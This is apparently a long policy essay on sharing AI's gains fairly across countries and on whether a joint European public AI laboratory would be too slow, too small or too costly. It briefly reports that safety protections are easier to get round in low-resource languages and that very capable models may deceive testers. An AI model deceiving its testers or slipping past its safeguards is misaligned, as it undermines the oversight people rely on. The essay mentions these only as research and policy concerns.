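Models also serve some languages and cultures much better than others. In November 2026 a UN scientific panel reported that models perform substantially worse in many under-represented languages, according to the UN innovation network's summary, *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*. Users can also get round a model's safety protections more easily in some languages with little written material. CEPA's *AI Has a Language Problem* adds that models cost more to use in some languages. Models process text in short pieces called tokens, and some languages need more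 tokens than English for the same content. Companies usually charge by the token, so if a language needs three times as many, its speakers pay three times as much for the same answer and wait longer for it.

Translation doesn't remove cultural errors. CEPA gives the example of a model that associates the word "dove" with peace in every language, although in Basque it can be an insult. Medical systems can fail similarly even when language isn't involved. The Tony Blair Institute describes a pneumonia detector trained on one hospital's data that was 20% less accurate on patients from other health systems because it had learned features specific to the hospital instead of clinical ones.

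### Three standards of fairness

Equality requires everyone to have the same. Priority means that a benefit matters more the worse off the person who gets it. Derek Parfit distinguished this view from equality in *Equality or Priority?* (1991). Sufficiency requires everyone to have enough. Harry Frankfurt defended it in *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987), arguing that if everyone had enough, it would not matter morally that some had more.

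These standards can rank the same policies differently. The table shows how many hours of useful AI service each person would get per month in three imaginary countries with equal populations. Thirty hours counts as enough, and all the numbers are invented.

| Policy | Poor country | Middle-income country | Rich country | Standard that favours it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same ration for everyone | 20 | 20 | 20 | Equality |
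| A subsidy for those who have least | 28 | 28 | 60 | Priority |
| A laboratory for the two richer countries | 10 | 35 | 70 | Sufficiency, if it counts people who have enough |

Someone who cared only about equality would choose the ration, even though everyone gets less than under the subsidy. Parfit called this the levelling-down objection, and it explains why few people care only about equality. Anyone who gives extra weight to the worse off would choose the subsidy, because its total is about the same as the laboratory's and the poor country gets almost three times as much.

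If sufficiency is measured by how many countries have enough, the laboratory does best, because it is the only policy that gives two countries enough. But it also leaves the poor country worse off than either of the other policies would. A defender of sufficiency could avoid this result by adding up how far each country falls short of 30 hours. The total shortfall is 30 hours with the ration, 20 with the laboratory and only 4 with the subsidy. "Enough for everyone" is therefore too vague to guide policy until its supporters decide how much it matters to bring someone closer to enough.

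The UN has mostly aimed for sufficiency, meaning enough AI capacity for every country. Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building* describes a proposed fund that would secure an "irreducible minimum capacity" in skills, compute, data and models for every country. The report sorts countries into five tiers. With an initial $1–3 billion, the fund could help some countries move up from the bottom tier to the next in two to four years.

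Whether access to a decent model is enough depends on what people use AI for. It is a reasonable standard for health and schooling. A nurse needs a model that reads X-rays well, and it doesn't matter to the patient that someone in Boston has a better one. In trade, a large gap does harm even when everyone has a decent model. A software firm in Lagos may lose customers to competitors in Boston if its model is a year behind theirs.

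### The argument in four steps

1. AI was built on publicly funded research and on text and data that nearly everyone helped to make.
2. Its gains are going to a few firms and countries.
3. People who contributed to AI, or who are badly off, have a claim to a share of these gains.
4. Shared public capacity would deliver that share better than taxes, aid or the market.

The third step combines two claims that favour different people, because many of the people who contributed most to AI are well off and many of the worst off contributed very little.

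### Who helped to make AI

Public money paid for much of the research behind AI. In the 2000s, for example, a Canadian institute with government funding supported work on neural networks when few companies were interested. Public supercomputers were important too. Volunteers and researchers trained the language model BLOOM on a French one, and the non-profit LAION used German and Italian ones (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, *Position*, 2026). This work led to many later open projects, including the image generator Stable Diffusion.

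The public also wrote most of the text used to train AI models. Dennis and colleagues report that some of the largest known training datasets contain more than 15 trillion tokens, equivalent to about 128 million books, with much of this text coming from the web. Tan, Vincent and colleagues point out that programmers who use AI coding agents also supply valuable data, which the companies capture, when they correct the agents' mistakes and reveal how they solve problems.

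The claim that nearly everyone helped write AI training data is exaggerated. People who have never been online wrote none of it, and most of the world's 7,000 or so languages barely appear in it. Companies also generate a growing share of the data themselves or pay experts to produce it.

Even a large contribution doesn't automatically create a claim. A novelist who learned to write from library books owes the library no royalties, and most publicly funded researchers publish their work for anyone to use. Thomas Paine's *Agrarian Justice* (1797) suggests a better version of the argument. Paine thought the earth was originally everyone's common property, so landowners owed the community rent for the land but could keep the value they had added by cultivating it. Similarly, an AI company could keep the value its engineers added and still owe something for the common stock of knowledge it started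 from. The analogy is imperfect because a landowner keeps other people off the land, while an AI company leaves the text available to others. The analogy is more convincing when the product competes with the contributors, as when a translator loses work to a system trained on translations.

Paying people in proportion to their contribution would do little for the poor. If a company set aside $1 billion a year and divided it according to how many tokens each person had contributed, someone who had put 10,000 words online would get about 90 cents, and someone who had never been online would get nothing. Paine instead wanted to pay everyone equally from the common fund. The contribution argument would help the clinic in Malawi only if human knowledge were likewise treated as a shared inheritance.

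### Who gains

The revenue from frontier AI goes to a few companies, but revenue is a poor measure of who benefits. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators captured only about 2% of the value of their innovations in the United States between 1948 and 2001, and that most of the rest went to consumers. If AI is similar, a farmer who gets a free, accurate weather forecast may gain far more from it than the developer does.

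Some gains of this kind already exist. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) describes AI that speeds up medical screening, gives farmers better forecasts and helps teachers prepare lessons. Some of these tools work through text messages, voice calls and basic phones.

Richer countries may still gain more. Roy (2026), in *AI could help developing countries reduce inequality*, reports a World Bank finding that the share of jobs exposed to automation by generative AI is more than three times as high in rich countries as in low- and middle-income ones. Exposure can mean that workers lose their jobs, but it also means that AI can make more work cheaper. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said in a UN release that the benefits "land where institutions, skills and data already exist".

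The second step is therefore true of profits and of the ability to build models. It is only partly true of the benefits of using them, which can spread widely but don't reach people who lack electricity, an internet connection or a school with time to try something new.

### What people owe to foreigners

Philosophers disagree about whether a Malawian has the same kind of claim on AI's gains as a citizen of the country that earns them. Thomas Nagel's *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005) argues that full socio-economic justice, including limits on inequality, applies only within a state. A state makes laws in its citizens' name and forces them to obey, so it owes them a justification for how those laws distribute advantages. It has no such relationship with foreigners. In Nagel's view, people owe foreigners help in desperate need and respect for their basic rights, but not equal shares.

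Charles Beitz argued in *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979) that trade and investment already join countries in a single system of cooperation. He therefore wanted Rawls's principle that inequalities should benefit the worst off to apply worldwide. AI fits this picture fairly well. Its chips depend on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories, and *Time* magazine reported in 2023 that Kenyan workers earning less than $2 an hour had labelled violent and abusive text for OpenAI.

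Thomas Pogge argues in *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002) that the governments of rich countries impose global rules, such as those on trade and patents, that foreseeably keep people poor when better rules are feasible. In his view, these governments are therefore harming the poor as well as failing to help them. This argument would apply to AI if, for example, export controls kept poor countries from buying chips they could afford. It is harder to apply to a company that merely sells a product few Malawians can afford.

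Nagel's view would allow the members of a joint European laboratory to keep most of the gains, provided they helped people in desperate need. On Beitz's view, they would have to ask what the laboratory did for the worst-off people anywhere, so making Luxembourg slightly better off would count for little. All three philosophers accept at least a duty to help with urgent needs. The case for sharing basic medical and educational tools therefore doesn't depend on which of them is right, but the case for giving poor countries a share of profits or ownership does.

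### Dividing 100 units of computing time

Suppose three states own a computing centre and have 100 units of time to divide. The rich large state has 80 million people and pays €800 million. The rich small state has 10 million people and pays €150 million, and the poor large state has 110 million people and pays €50 million. "Need" here means the number of people without adequate access to AI, which is 8 million in the rich large state, 2 million in the rich small state and 90 million in the poor large state.

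| Rule | Rich large state | Rich small state | Poor large state |
|---|---|---|---|
| By contribution | 80 | 15 | 5 |
| By population | 40 | 5 | 55 |
| By need | 8 | 2 | 90 |

If the states divide the time by contribution, a resident of the rich small state gets 33 times as much as a resident of the poor one. Dividing it by population gives every resident the same amount. Dividing it by need gives priority to the people with the least, but the rich large state then pays 80% of the bill for 8% of the time, and it would probably rather buy its own machines. If it left, only 20 units would remain, and the poor state's share would fall from 90 units to fewer than 20. A rule that strongly favours the poor can therefore leave them with less than a rule that favours them modestly and keeps the rich states in.

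One compromise is to divide 30 units by need and the other 70 by contribution. The rich large state would get 58.4 units, the rich small state 11.1 and the poor state 30.5, six times what it would get by contribution alone. The rich large state would still gain from sharing the centre if each shared unit were worth at least 37% more to it than a unit of its own, perhaps because the larger centre could train models that the state couldn't train alone.

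Contributions needn't be in money. T20 South Africa's *Unlocking AI Capacity in Low and Middle Income Countries* (2025) recommends that the G20 set standards for valuing data, compute and experts' time. If the poor state supplied medical records and recordings of its languages that the partners valued at €150 million, its share by contribution would rise from 5 units to about 17. This might also be fairer, because the original rule would have let the centre get the data for free.

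The poor state may not be able to use 90 units, or even 30. Dennis and colleagues warn that computing power has limited value without people who know how to use it. It would help if the state could save its units, sell them, or exchange them for a finished model that the centre runs for the state's schools and clinics.

### Whether shared public capacity would do better

The market has already spread access to AI much faster than any government programme. Access could spread further if AI companies charged less in poorer countries, as drug companies sometimes do. Open-weight models are free to download, but Tan, Vincent and colleagues stress that they still cost money to run. They compare such a model to an enormous library of free books where ordinary readers have to pay a guide to find anything. A public laboratory that only released weights would not solve this problem.

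Markets do worst at serving languages whose speakers have little money, because someone has to pay for data collection and testing however few customers there are. Serving these languages is the best example of what shared public capacity could do better. European governments have tried to build language models separately. Tan, Vincent and colleagues list publicly supported models for French, Swedish, Finnish, Norwegian and Italian, and conclude that these efforts split public resources so finely that none had enough compute to reach the frontier. European researchers are now working together on multilingual models such as OpenEuroLLM.

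A European laboratory would naturally begin with its own members' languages, and Chichewa, which most Malawians speak, would come late, if at all. Serving small languages also doesn't require a frontier laboratory. The Canadian company Cohere collected data in dozens of neglected languages for its Aya project. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes an African AI factory initiative that develops models in African languages and prices its services in local currencies, so customers don't need dollars.

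Taxes are better suited than a public laboratory to sharing income. A government can tax an AI company's profits and pay the money out without building anything. A public laboratory might reduce OpenAI's profits by competing, but it would receive none of them. But the companies' home governments can tax them most easily, and they answer to their own voters. American taxes could easily make AI's gains fairer among Americans without doing anything for Malawi.

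Aid can reach Malawi, and it is probably a cheaper way to meet basic needs than a laboratory. The CERN for AI proposal would cost at least €30 billion over three years, about ten times what the UN is seeking for its fund. Internet connections, electricity and training would help people who are offline more than a new model would.

The main weakness of aid is that donors can withdraw it or use it to get their way. The United States dismantled its aid agency, USAID, in 2025. Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful countries could use AI benefits to pressure weaker ones. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, say earlier benefit-sharing schemes rarely reduced imbalances of power. In global health, for instance, poorer countries have supplied genetic material for research but usually not received the resulting products.

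A member of a joint laboratory, by contrast, could have a legal right to its share and a vote on the rules. This is an advantage over aid, but poor countries get it only if they are members or have a contract they can enforce. The fourth step therefore holds for a laboratory that admits them, but not for one that only promises to consider them later.

### What governments have agreed to share

In February 2026 New Delhi hosted the first of the global AI summits held in a developing country. The declaration published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries as endorsers, including the United States and China, along with the EU and a UN agricultural fund. They agreed that affordable access to AI resources was important and "took note" of a voluntary, non-binding Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, but nothing in the declaration is enforceable. In the same month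 Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Global Imbalances in AI*, asked the G7 for enforceable guarantees of access to compute, data, models and platforms.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres called at the summit for a Global Fund on AI with a target of $3 billion, according to the UN's text of the speech. That would be about $4 for each of the nearly 700 million people in extreme poverty, so the fund would have to choose its projects carefully. The Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund* reports that more than 20 countries have nominated centres for a UN network to share training and expertise.

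Delegations from 163 countries attended the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The chairs saw growing agreement that countries need the capacity to develop and govern AI as well as access to it. The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, asked for financing and measurable progress in its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026). Chatham House thinks the process can help countries agree on technical standards but cannot bind the United States or China. The next session is in May 2027.

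Development banks may disburse money sooner. In October, Whitehead (2026) reported in *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation* that the African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme were starting a joint AI initiative in five countries.

### A club of middle powers

Most of the proposed laboratories would belong to rich countries. All seven founders of the EFAI laboratory are high-income countries. Suppose the United States has 100 units of AI capacity per person, Europe 40 and Malawi 2. If a joint laboratory doubles Europe's figure to 80, the gap between Europe and the United States falls from 60 to 20, but the gap between Europe and Malawi grows from 38 to 78. By the standard of priority, the laboratory has achieved almost nothing, because the worst off have no more capacity than before.

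Poorer countries could lose from a new laboratory, because it would compete with them for chips and researchers. Abecassis and colleagues suggest that the middle powers could "call home" leading researchers from abroad, but a laboratory in Paris that paid well would attract people from Dakar as readily as from California.

The founders could reduce these problems by reserving some computing time for poorer countries, offering them membership at a fee scaled to income, or paying for models in their languages. These measures would cost money without helping the founders' own voters much, so a laboratory short of funds would probably cut them first if they were only a policy. The founders should therefore write them into the founding agreement.

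### Using AI or building it

The Tony Blair Institute argues that poorer countries have more to gain from using AI well than from competing at the frontier. It points to Germany and Japan, which caught up with the leaders of the first wave of industrial invention by adopting proven technologies and reorganising their state institutions to use them. On this view, a health ministry should spend on electricity, good records and trained staff before considering training a model.

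The institute has received large donations from Larry Ellison, whose company Oracle sells cloud computing, so readers might be somewhat cautious about its advice to buy rather than build. But other bodies have reached similar conclusions. The World Bank says that developing countries don't need enormous general-purpose models. According to UNIN's summary, the UN panel's November brief finds that applications designed for specific tasks have already brought documented benefits in health and agriculture.

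None of them recommends simply importing AI. The World Bank wants countries to "adopt, adapt, and advance", which includes fitting tools to local languages and avoiding dependence on a single supplier. In July, The Next Web (2026) reported the UN panel's warning that poorer countries might be unable to build, inspect or audit the systems they depend on. Inspecting and adapting a model takes skilled people and good local data, but far less computing power than training a frontier model.

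This weakens the equity case for a frontier laboratory in every country, but some of the case for a shared laboratory remains. A shared laboratory could spare Malawi the cost of training its own model and give it one that Malawian specialists could examine and change. Malawi would gain little, however, unless the laboratory also helped train those specialists.

### Open release and misuse

Releasing a public model's weights is the simplest way to share it with people outside the member states. *Public AI*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, calls for public bodies to release the main components of their systems under open licences and to provide AI as a global digital public good. Anyone could adapt an openly released model to a neglected language without asking permission, and no government could later cut off their access.

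Criminals have the same freedom. According to the Transformer article *Yoshua Bengio*, the International AI Safety Report 2026, which Bengio led, emphasises that AI's scientific abilities have increased the threat of new biological weapons, and describes AI's growing use in cyberattacks. Tan, Vincent and colleagues favour openness but acknowledge that open models are often less safe than closed ones, because safety work needs steady funding that volunteers and poorer organisations can't supply.

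Keeping some AI model weights closed can serve equity as well as the safety of rich countries. The news agency IPS reports a warning that developing countries are disproportionately exposed to the misuse of AI because they have limited means to reduce the harm. A country with few hospitals, for example, would suffer badly in an engineered epidemic.

In *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025) try to combine redistribution of gains and technology transfer with limits on the spread of dangerous capabilities. A laboratory could do this by releasing most of its models openly, running the most dangerous ones itself, and selling access to them at prices scaled to national income. Poor users would then benefit from the best model but would depend on the laboratory for continued access, so they would need guaranteed terms and a way to appeal.

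The decision should also depend on what people can already download. If a public model is no more capable than existing open-weight models, and no easier to misuse, keeping it closed protects hardly anyone and deprives poorer users of a model they could adapt. If it would give an attacker significantly more help than any model already available, the laboratory should keep the weights private and provide access to the model as a service.

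## The objection that a public lab would be too slow and too small

Critics of joint laboratories expect that nobody would want a public lab's models. If they are right, legitimacy, resilience and equity are poor reasons to build one. They argue that governments take years to agree on, fund and equip a shared project, while private companies replace their best models within months, so the lab's models would be out of date by the time they were released. They add that even if the lab opened on time, it would have too few chips and too little money to keep up.

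The argument also needs the premise that a model behind the frontier isn't worth having, which is true for some purposes and false for others. A recurring delay is more serious than a single one. A laboratory that opens two years late can still use the chips and published research available when it opens. But if it takes six months longer than its rivals to build each model, it will never catch up.

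### Where the time goes

Founding a laboratory does not have to take years. The seven governments behind the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) chose an existing legal form, and the Commission has promised to fast-track the approvals, so the laboratory should start work about half a year after its launch in December 2026. Long delays often come from drafting a new treaty and waiting for every parliament to ratify it. A small group of states can avoid both by starting under existing law and letting others join later. However, the governments must have done some negotiating before the announcement, and EFAI has yet to meet its start date.

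Buying a public lab's computers can take longer than founding the lab. Hart (2026), in *AMD Wins €387.8M Europe AI Supercomputer Deal*, reports that the EU opened the tender for LUMI-AI, a supercomputer in Finland, in May 2025 and signed the contract on 31 August 2026. The machine is due in the second half of 2027. The contract is for a chip that AMD had not yet put on sale when bidding opened, so the wait didn't leave Finland with old chips.

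A budget set years before the cluster opens is a bigger problem. Abecassis and colleagues assume that the cost of the world's leading AI cluster grows 1.9 times a year. If governments set aside enough money to match the leader today, and their cluster opens *T* years later, it will have cost 1/1.9^*T* as much as the leading one then, or 28% after two years and 15% after three. Governments could avoid this by buying chips in yearly batches from a growing budget. They could also rent computing power at first, although the Oxford authors warn that renting from foreign companies creates the dependence that the laboratory is supposed to reduce.

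Hiring is slow when a public body has to offer civil-service pay to people whom companies also want. *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* (Reddel and Pataki, for the think tank Centre for Future Generations) cites a study that found 55% of top AI talent in the United States and Britain alone. It recommends recruiting people from industry who have built large clusters, and a few famous scientists whom others will want to join, as the British and American AI safety institutes did with Geoffrey Irving and Paul Christiano. Salaries are a smaller obstacle than they seem, since paying 300 people €300,000 each would cost €90 million a year, and EFAI's private partners have promised an average of €160 million a year. But companies can also offer shares, which a non-profit laboratory can't.

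Research is slow when scientists have to wait for permission or for machines. The laboratory can avoid waits for permission by keeping member governments out of daily decisions. Waits for machines are harder to avoid if it borrows time on several countries' supercomputers. Jupiter in Germany uses Nvidia chips and LUMI-AI will use AMD's, so engineers would have to adapt their software to both. Unlike a late opening, this extra work would slow down every model the laboratory made.

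### What 100 million hours can buy

EFAI is to start with more than €1 billion, according to the Élysée, including the companies' €800 million, with whatever influence that brings. The 100 million hours of public computing that the participating countries plan to supply each year are GPU-hours. A GPU is the kind of chip that does most AI work, and one GPU-hour is one such chip running for an hour. There are 8,760 hours in a year, so the number of chips running constantly would be:

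100,000,000 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 11,400

EFAI would have a little under half as many GPUs as Jupiter. Soon after Mario Draghi's September 2024 report on European competitiveness, Reddel and Pataki estimated that a European laboratory would need about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips to compete with the leading companies by 2026. Each GB200 holds two GPUs, so the laboratory would need about 400,000 GPUs, 35 times as many as EFAI would have. Each of those GPUs does about two and a half times as much work as one of Jupiter's, so if EFAI's hours are on machines like Jupiter, the laboratory would need closer to 90 times EFAI's computing power.

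The gap in money is larger still. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. At the exchange rate in the Associated Press' *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026), that is nearly 800 times EFAI's first €1 billion. Anthropic will spend the money over several years, and much of it will go on serving customers rather than research, but 1% of it would still be almost eight times that first €1 billion.

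EFAI could nevertheless train a large model. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model took about 2.8 million GPU-hours (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024). EFAI would have enough computing time for 35 such runs a year, though DeepSeek's figure leaves out earlier experiments and V3 is now two years old. Matching the newest models would be far harder. At a guessed €2 per GPU-hour, EFAI's yearly allowance is worth about $230 million. That is roughly half of the $480 million that Abecassis and colleagues give for the leading training run of 2025, and a twelfth of the $2.8 billion they project for 2027, when EFAI is due to open.

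But EFAI's founders plan to go beyond current models rather than match them. Their description of its work is headed "Beyond Large Language Models", and they say they want projects that are too long-term for venture capital and need too much computing power for universities. EFAI's small size is then less of a problem, since testing a new idea usually takes fewer chips than scaling up an old one. It's also too early to call EFAI late, because the kind of AI it wants to develop doesn't exist yet.

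The plan's new ideas may fail, and if one works, EFAI's commitment to open science means that a company with 35 times as many chips can read about it and scale it up first. EFAI also could not serve as a backup for today's AI. If Washington cut off every American model in 2028, EFAI would have no language model to give to hospitals, because it would have spent its time on other kinds of AI. Telecompaper describes EFAI as part of an effort to reduce reliance on American and Chinese providers, but EFAI could do this only if its research succeeded or its founders gave it a second task.

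### The gigafactories and the Grand Challenge

The EU's larger plan is for up to seven AI gigafactories, data centres with at least 100,000 advanced chips each. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, reports that each would be about four times as powerful as the EU's largest current data centre. Governments and the EU would pay about €10 billion and private investors €20 billion. The timetable below draws on the European Commission's summary, the terms in EUbusiness' *EU launches €30 bn AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* (2026), and later press reports.

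| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announces €20 billion for gigafactories |
| June 2025 | An informal call attracts 77 proposals for 60 sites in 16 countries |
| January 2026 | The EU changes its supercomputing law to include gigafactories |
| 30 July 2026 | Formal bidding opens, with a deadline of 12 November |
| October 2026 | The Commission extends the deadline to 3 December |
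| November 2026 | The Commission extends the deadline again, to 30 December |
| Early 2027 | Expected choice of winners |
| 2027 | Expected start of construction |
| Within 18 months of signing | Expected start of operations |

If the winners sign in the middle of 2027, the gigafactories may not open until the end of 2028, almost four years after von der Leyen's announcement. At the Oxford growth rate, the world's leading cluster would by then cost more than ten times as much as a cluster that matched the leader's cost at the time of the announcement.

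Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that the October extension came after no bids had arrived. Bidders for large contracts often wait until the last days, so this alone is limited evidence of failure. But the second extension, which El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026) reported on 30 November, suggests that investors still weren't ready. Sending in an informal proposal is much easier than promising several billion euros. Stan also reported at the launch that only about €1 billion of the €30 billion was committed. In late October, Economía Digital's *Bruselas abre las gigafactorías de IA a países de fuera* (2026) described the call as open to companies from the United States, Britain, Japan and India, to attract capital.

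Even a finished gigafactory would not automatically be available to a public laboratory. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) notes that the tender calls for a "predominantly industrial, market-driven model". Governments could ask for computing time in return for their money. If they pay a third of the cost and get a third of the time, seven gigafactories would give them the equivalent of about 233,000 chips, or 20 times what EFAI has. This would enlarge a public laboratory more than any likely increase in EFAI's budget.

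The Frontier AI Grand Challenge, a competition to build a large European model, has moved much faster. The European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026) announced it in February and asked for a model equivalent to at least 400 billion parameters. Petryszyn's *Unia Europejska chce mieć swój ChatGPT* (2026) reports that by June the Commission had chosen the EUROPA consortium, led by the Italian company Domyn with Germany's Fraunhofer research organisation. Dutch IT Channel's *EUROPA-consortium wint AI-miljoenenproject* says the model will be open and is meant to work in all 24 official EU languages. By comparison, OpenEuroLLM, an existing public project that uses supercomputers in several countries, works on models with 9 and 32 billion parameters.

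The Grand Challenge avoided the gigafactories' delays by using machines that Europe already had, but this also keeps its prize small. The winner gets up to 2.5% of the EU's shared supercomputing capacity for a year. If that capacity were 60,000 AI chips, two and a half times as many as Jupiter has, the prize would be up to 1,500 chips, or about 13 million GPU-hours. DeepSeek's example suggests that this is enough to train a model of the required size. The European Commission also wants the model to outperform the best existing systems on a range of tasks, and 1,500 chips are much less likely to be enough for that.

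### The Oxford case a year later

In November 2025, Abecassis and colleagues argued that the middle powers already had most of what they needed to build frontier models together. They didn't expect these countries to match American or Chinese spending, and didn't think they needed to. DeepSeek and the French company Mistral had built models somewhat below the frontier for much less money. A joint laboratory could likewise concentrate on better methods and on reliability, which businesses want and can't easily buy.

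Their evidence about talent is that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers on Google Scholar either work outside the United States and China or come from other countries. A French scientist who has spent 20 years in California counts towards the 87. The figure therefore shows how many people the middle powers could try to recruit, but is little guide to how many would come. Citation counts also favour established scientists over the engineers who keep a large training run going. The Oxford authors point out that Meta had plenty of chips and data but seems to have struggled to reach the frontier partly because it lacked enough leading researchers. They take this to show that talent matters as much as computing power, but it also suggests that a public laboratory could struggle to hire enough researchers, since Meta can pay far more.

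The argument about computing power has weakened since the memo was written. It relied on having five gigafactories by 2027 and Alice Recoque, a large French supercomputer, in 2026. EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) now gives 2027 as the expected date for Alice Recoque, and no gigafactory contract has been awarded. Each gigafactory would need at least €4–5 billion, about a quarter of the $20.6 billion that the memo projects for the leading cluster of 2028. Seven gigafactories would cost more than that cluster, but spreading the money over seven sites with different owners makes it harder to use for one model. According to the memo, computing centres in different countries can train a model together, although concentrated computing power still has some advantage.

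Delay has also made the task more expensive. The memo assumes that the leading training run costs 2.4 times as much each year. At that rate, matching it cost more than twice as much in November 2026 as in November 2025. The memo also warned that the gap might widen if AI systems became good enough to speed up AI research. Leading companies now give their models a growing share of that research, so a laboratory that starts behind may also have weaker tools for catching up.

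The memo's point about methods has held up better. A laboratory with the right staff could probably still build a good model for a small fraction of what the leaders spend, as DeepSeek did. But efficient methods rarely stay secret for long, and companies with more chips can use them too. The memo makes a good case that middle powers could stay fairly close to the frontier, but a weaker one that they could reach it. It also argues that even a laboratory that fell short would bring researchers home, produce good datasets and help governments use AI. That is true, though governments could buy some of these things more cheaply without the laboratory.

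### How near the frontier is near enough

A backup only has to match the best open-weight models, and a laboratory can do that by running one of them. The Oxford authors object that some licences forbid certain uses (Meta's Llama, for instance, prohibits most military ones) and that governments may stop the release of more capable models. These are good reasons for members to be able to train their own model, but they don't require that model to be the best in the world.

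A backup's size matters more than whether it is up to date, because many people would need it at once. Suppose each of EFAI's 11,400 chips could produce 1,000 tokens a second. If they did nothing else, they could produce about 985 billion tokens a day, or 3,600 for each of the 272 million people in the seven founding states. That is enough for a few pages of text each, but far too little if offices relied on AI agents, which can use millions of tokens on a single task.

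A public laboratory could also serve as a benchmark for private companies. Governments know little about what it costs to run a large model safely, and a laboratory that did so would give them a figure to compare with the companies' prices and justifications. Andrei Shleifer showed in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (1985) how a regulator can control a monopoly's price by looking at the costs of similar firms. The comparison works only if the firms are similar. Suppose a company charges $10 for a task with its newest model and $4 with last year's, and the laboratory can do the task as well as last year's model for $2. The company will probably have to cut the $4 price, but it can keep charging $10 to anyone who needs the newest model. A laboratory a year behind would therefore protect ordinary users much better than those who need the newest model.

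Setting a benchmark for safety is less demanding. If the laboratory published its safety tests and let outsiders inspect its training, companies would find it harder to claim that such openness is impossible. They might still reply that the laboratory can be open because its models are less capable.

Most public services can manage with an older model. Some need accuracy in a language with few speakers, or need to keep records private, and a public model might serve them better than the newest American one. The exceptions are services that face an opponent, such as cyber-defence. A tax office that uses an old model to look for fraud may fail to catch fraudsters who use a new one, and its disadvantage will grow each time AI companies release a better model.

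To influence safety, a public laboratory would need the most capable models for at least some of its work. Some dangers, such as skill at deceiving testers, may appear only in very capable systems. A laboratory can't study these dangers in weaker models, though a company might agree to give it access to a more capable one. Other safety work, such as studying how models represent information, can use older models. Reddel and Pataki cite an analysis by the research organisation RAND to argue that a public laboratory could quickly overtake industry in trustworthy AI, because companies invest much more in capability than in safety. This is plausible for neglected research questions, but companies might not use the methods the laboratory publishes.

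Abecassis and colleagues argue that a partnership could influence the field without leading it. Its members would have more weight in international negotiations, and companies might become more responsible to keep researchers who would otherwise leave for a laboratory they respected. Both effects would probably shrink as the laboratory fell further behind. An American official has little reason to make concessions to a country for a two-year-old model, and ambitious researchers want to work on the best systems.

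A laboratory a year behind the companies would have limited influence over how they build their most dangerous systems, which is the decision most important to the legitimacy argument. The objection therefore weakens the legitimacy case for a joint laboratory more than it weakens the resilience case.

### Whether catching up would speed up a race

Some people worry more that a public laboratory would succeed than that it would be too slow or too small. If companies are already cutting corners to stay ahead of one another, another competitor near the front could make them cut more.

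*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a simple mathematical model in which several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team decides how much care to take, and taking less makes it faster but makes disaster more likely if it wins. In the model, adding teams can increase the danger, especially when taking risks helps a team more than skill does. The danger also grows when teams would hate to see a rival win, and when they know how far the others have got. The model assumes that the first team to finish gains an enormous advantage, so it's less relevant if AI keeps improving gradually and several developers share the lead.

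A joint laboratory would add a team, and if it published its progress, the other teams would know how close it was. It could also reduce the danger if its founders cared less about winning than a company's shareholders do, or if it replaced several national projects. Reddel and Pataki think it would avoid many of the companies' competitive pressures because it would serve society rather than shareholders. But states compete too, and the same article calls the project possibly Europe's last chance to catch up, while the Oxford memo warns that a window of opportunity is closing. Ministers who fund a laboratory for these reasons may be impatient if its safety team asks for another six months.

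OpenAI's history supports the worry. Its founders set it up as a non-profit in 2015, partly because they didn't want Google to be the first to develop very powerful AI. Seven years later it released ChatGPT, and Google hurried to respond. OpenAI joined the race despite its founders' good intentions and its initial lack of shareholders. However, a laboratory with secure public funding would have less need to raise money from investors.

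Critics can argue that a public laboratory would be useless if it were slow and dangerous if it were fast. They can't argue that it would be both hopelessly slow and much worse for the race, because a laboratory that is far behind won't make the leading developers hurry. The argument is a serious one against a laboratory meant to beat OpenAI, but it is weaker against one that aims to stay about a year behind, which could still run hospitals' software without speeding up the race. Such a laboratory would have to be careful about what it published, since open research could help developers who were close behind the leaders.

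The founders could write this aim into the laboratory's charter. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another project and start assisting it if that project shared its values, cared about safety and came close to building human-level AI first. OpenAI itself decides when that promise applies. Seven governments could make a stricter promise by barring their laboratory from training any model more capable than the best already on the market unless an independent panel agreed. The laboratory would lose some ambitious researchers because of this rule, and the panel would have to judge a model's likely abilities before anyone had trained it.

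## The objection that a public lab would waste money

A public laboratory could open on time, keep up with the frontier and still be a bad use of public money. Critics who call such a project inefficient may mean that it would pay too much for what it produced, such as €3 billion for a model that a company could train for €2 billion. Economists call this a failure of productive efficiency. Or critics may mean that the product wouldn't be worth having, however little it cost to make, which economists call a failure of allocative efficiency.

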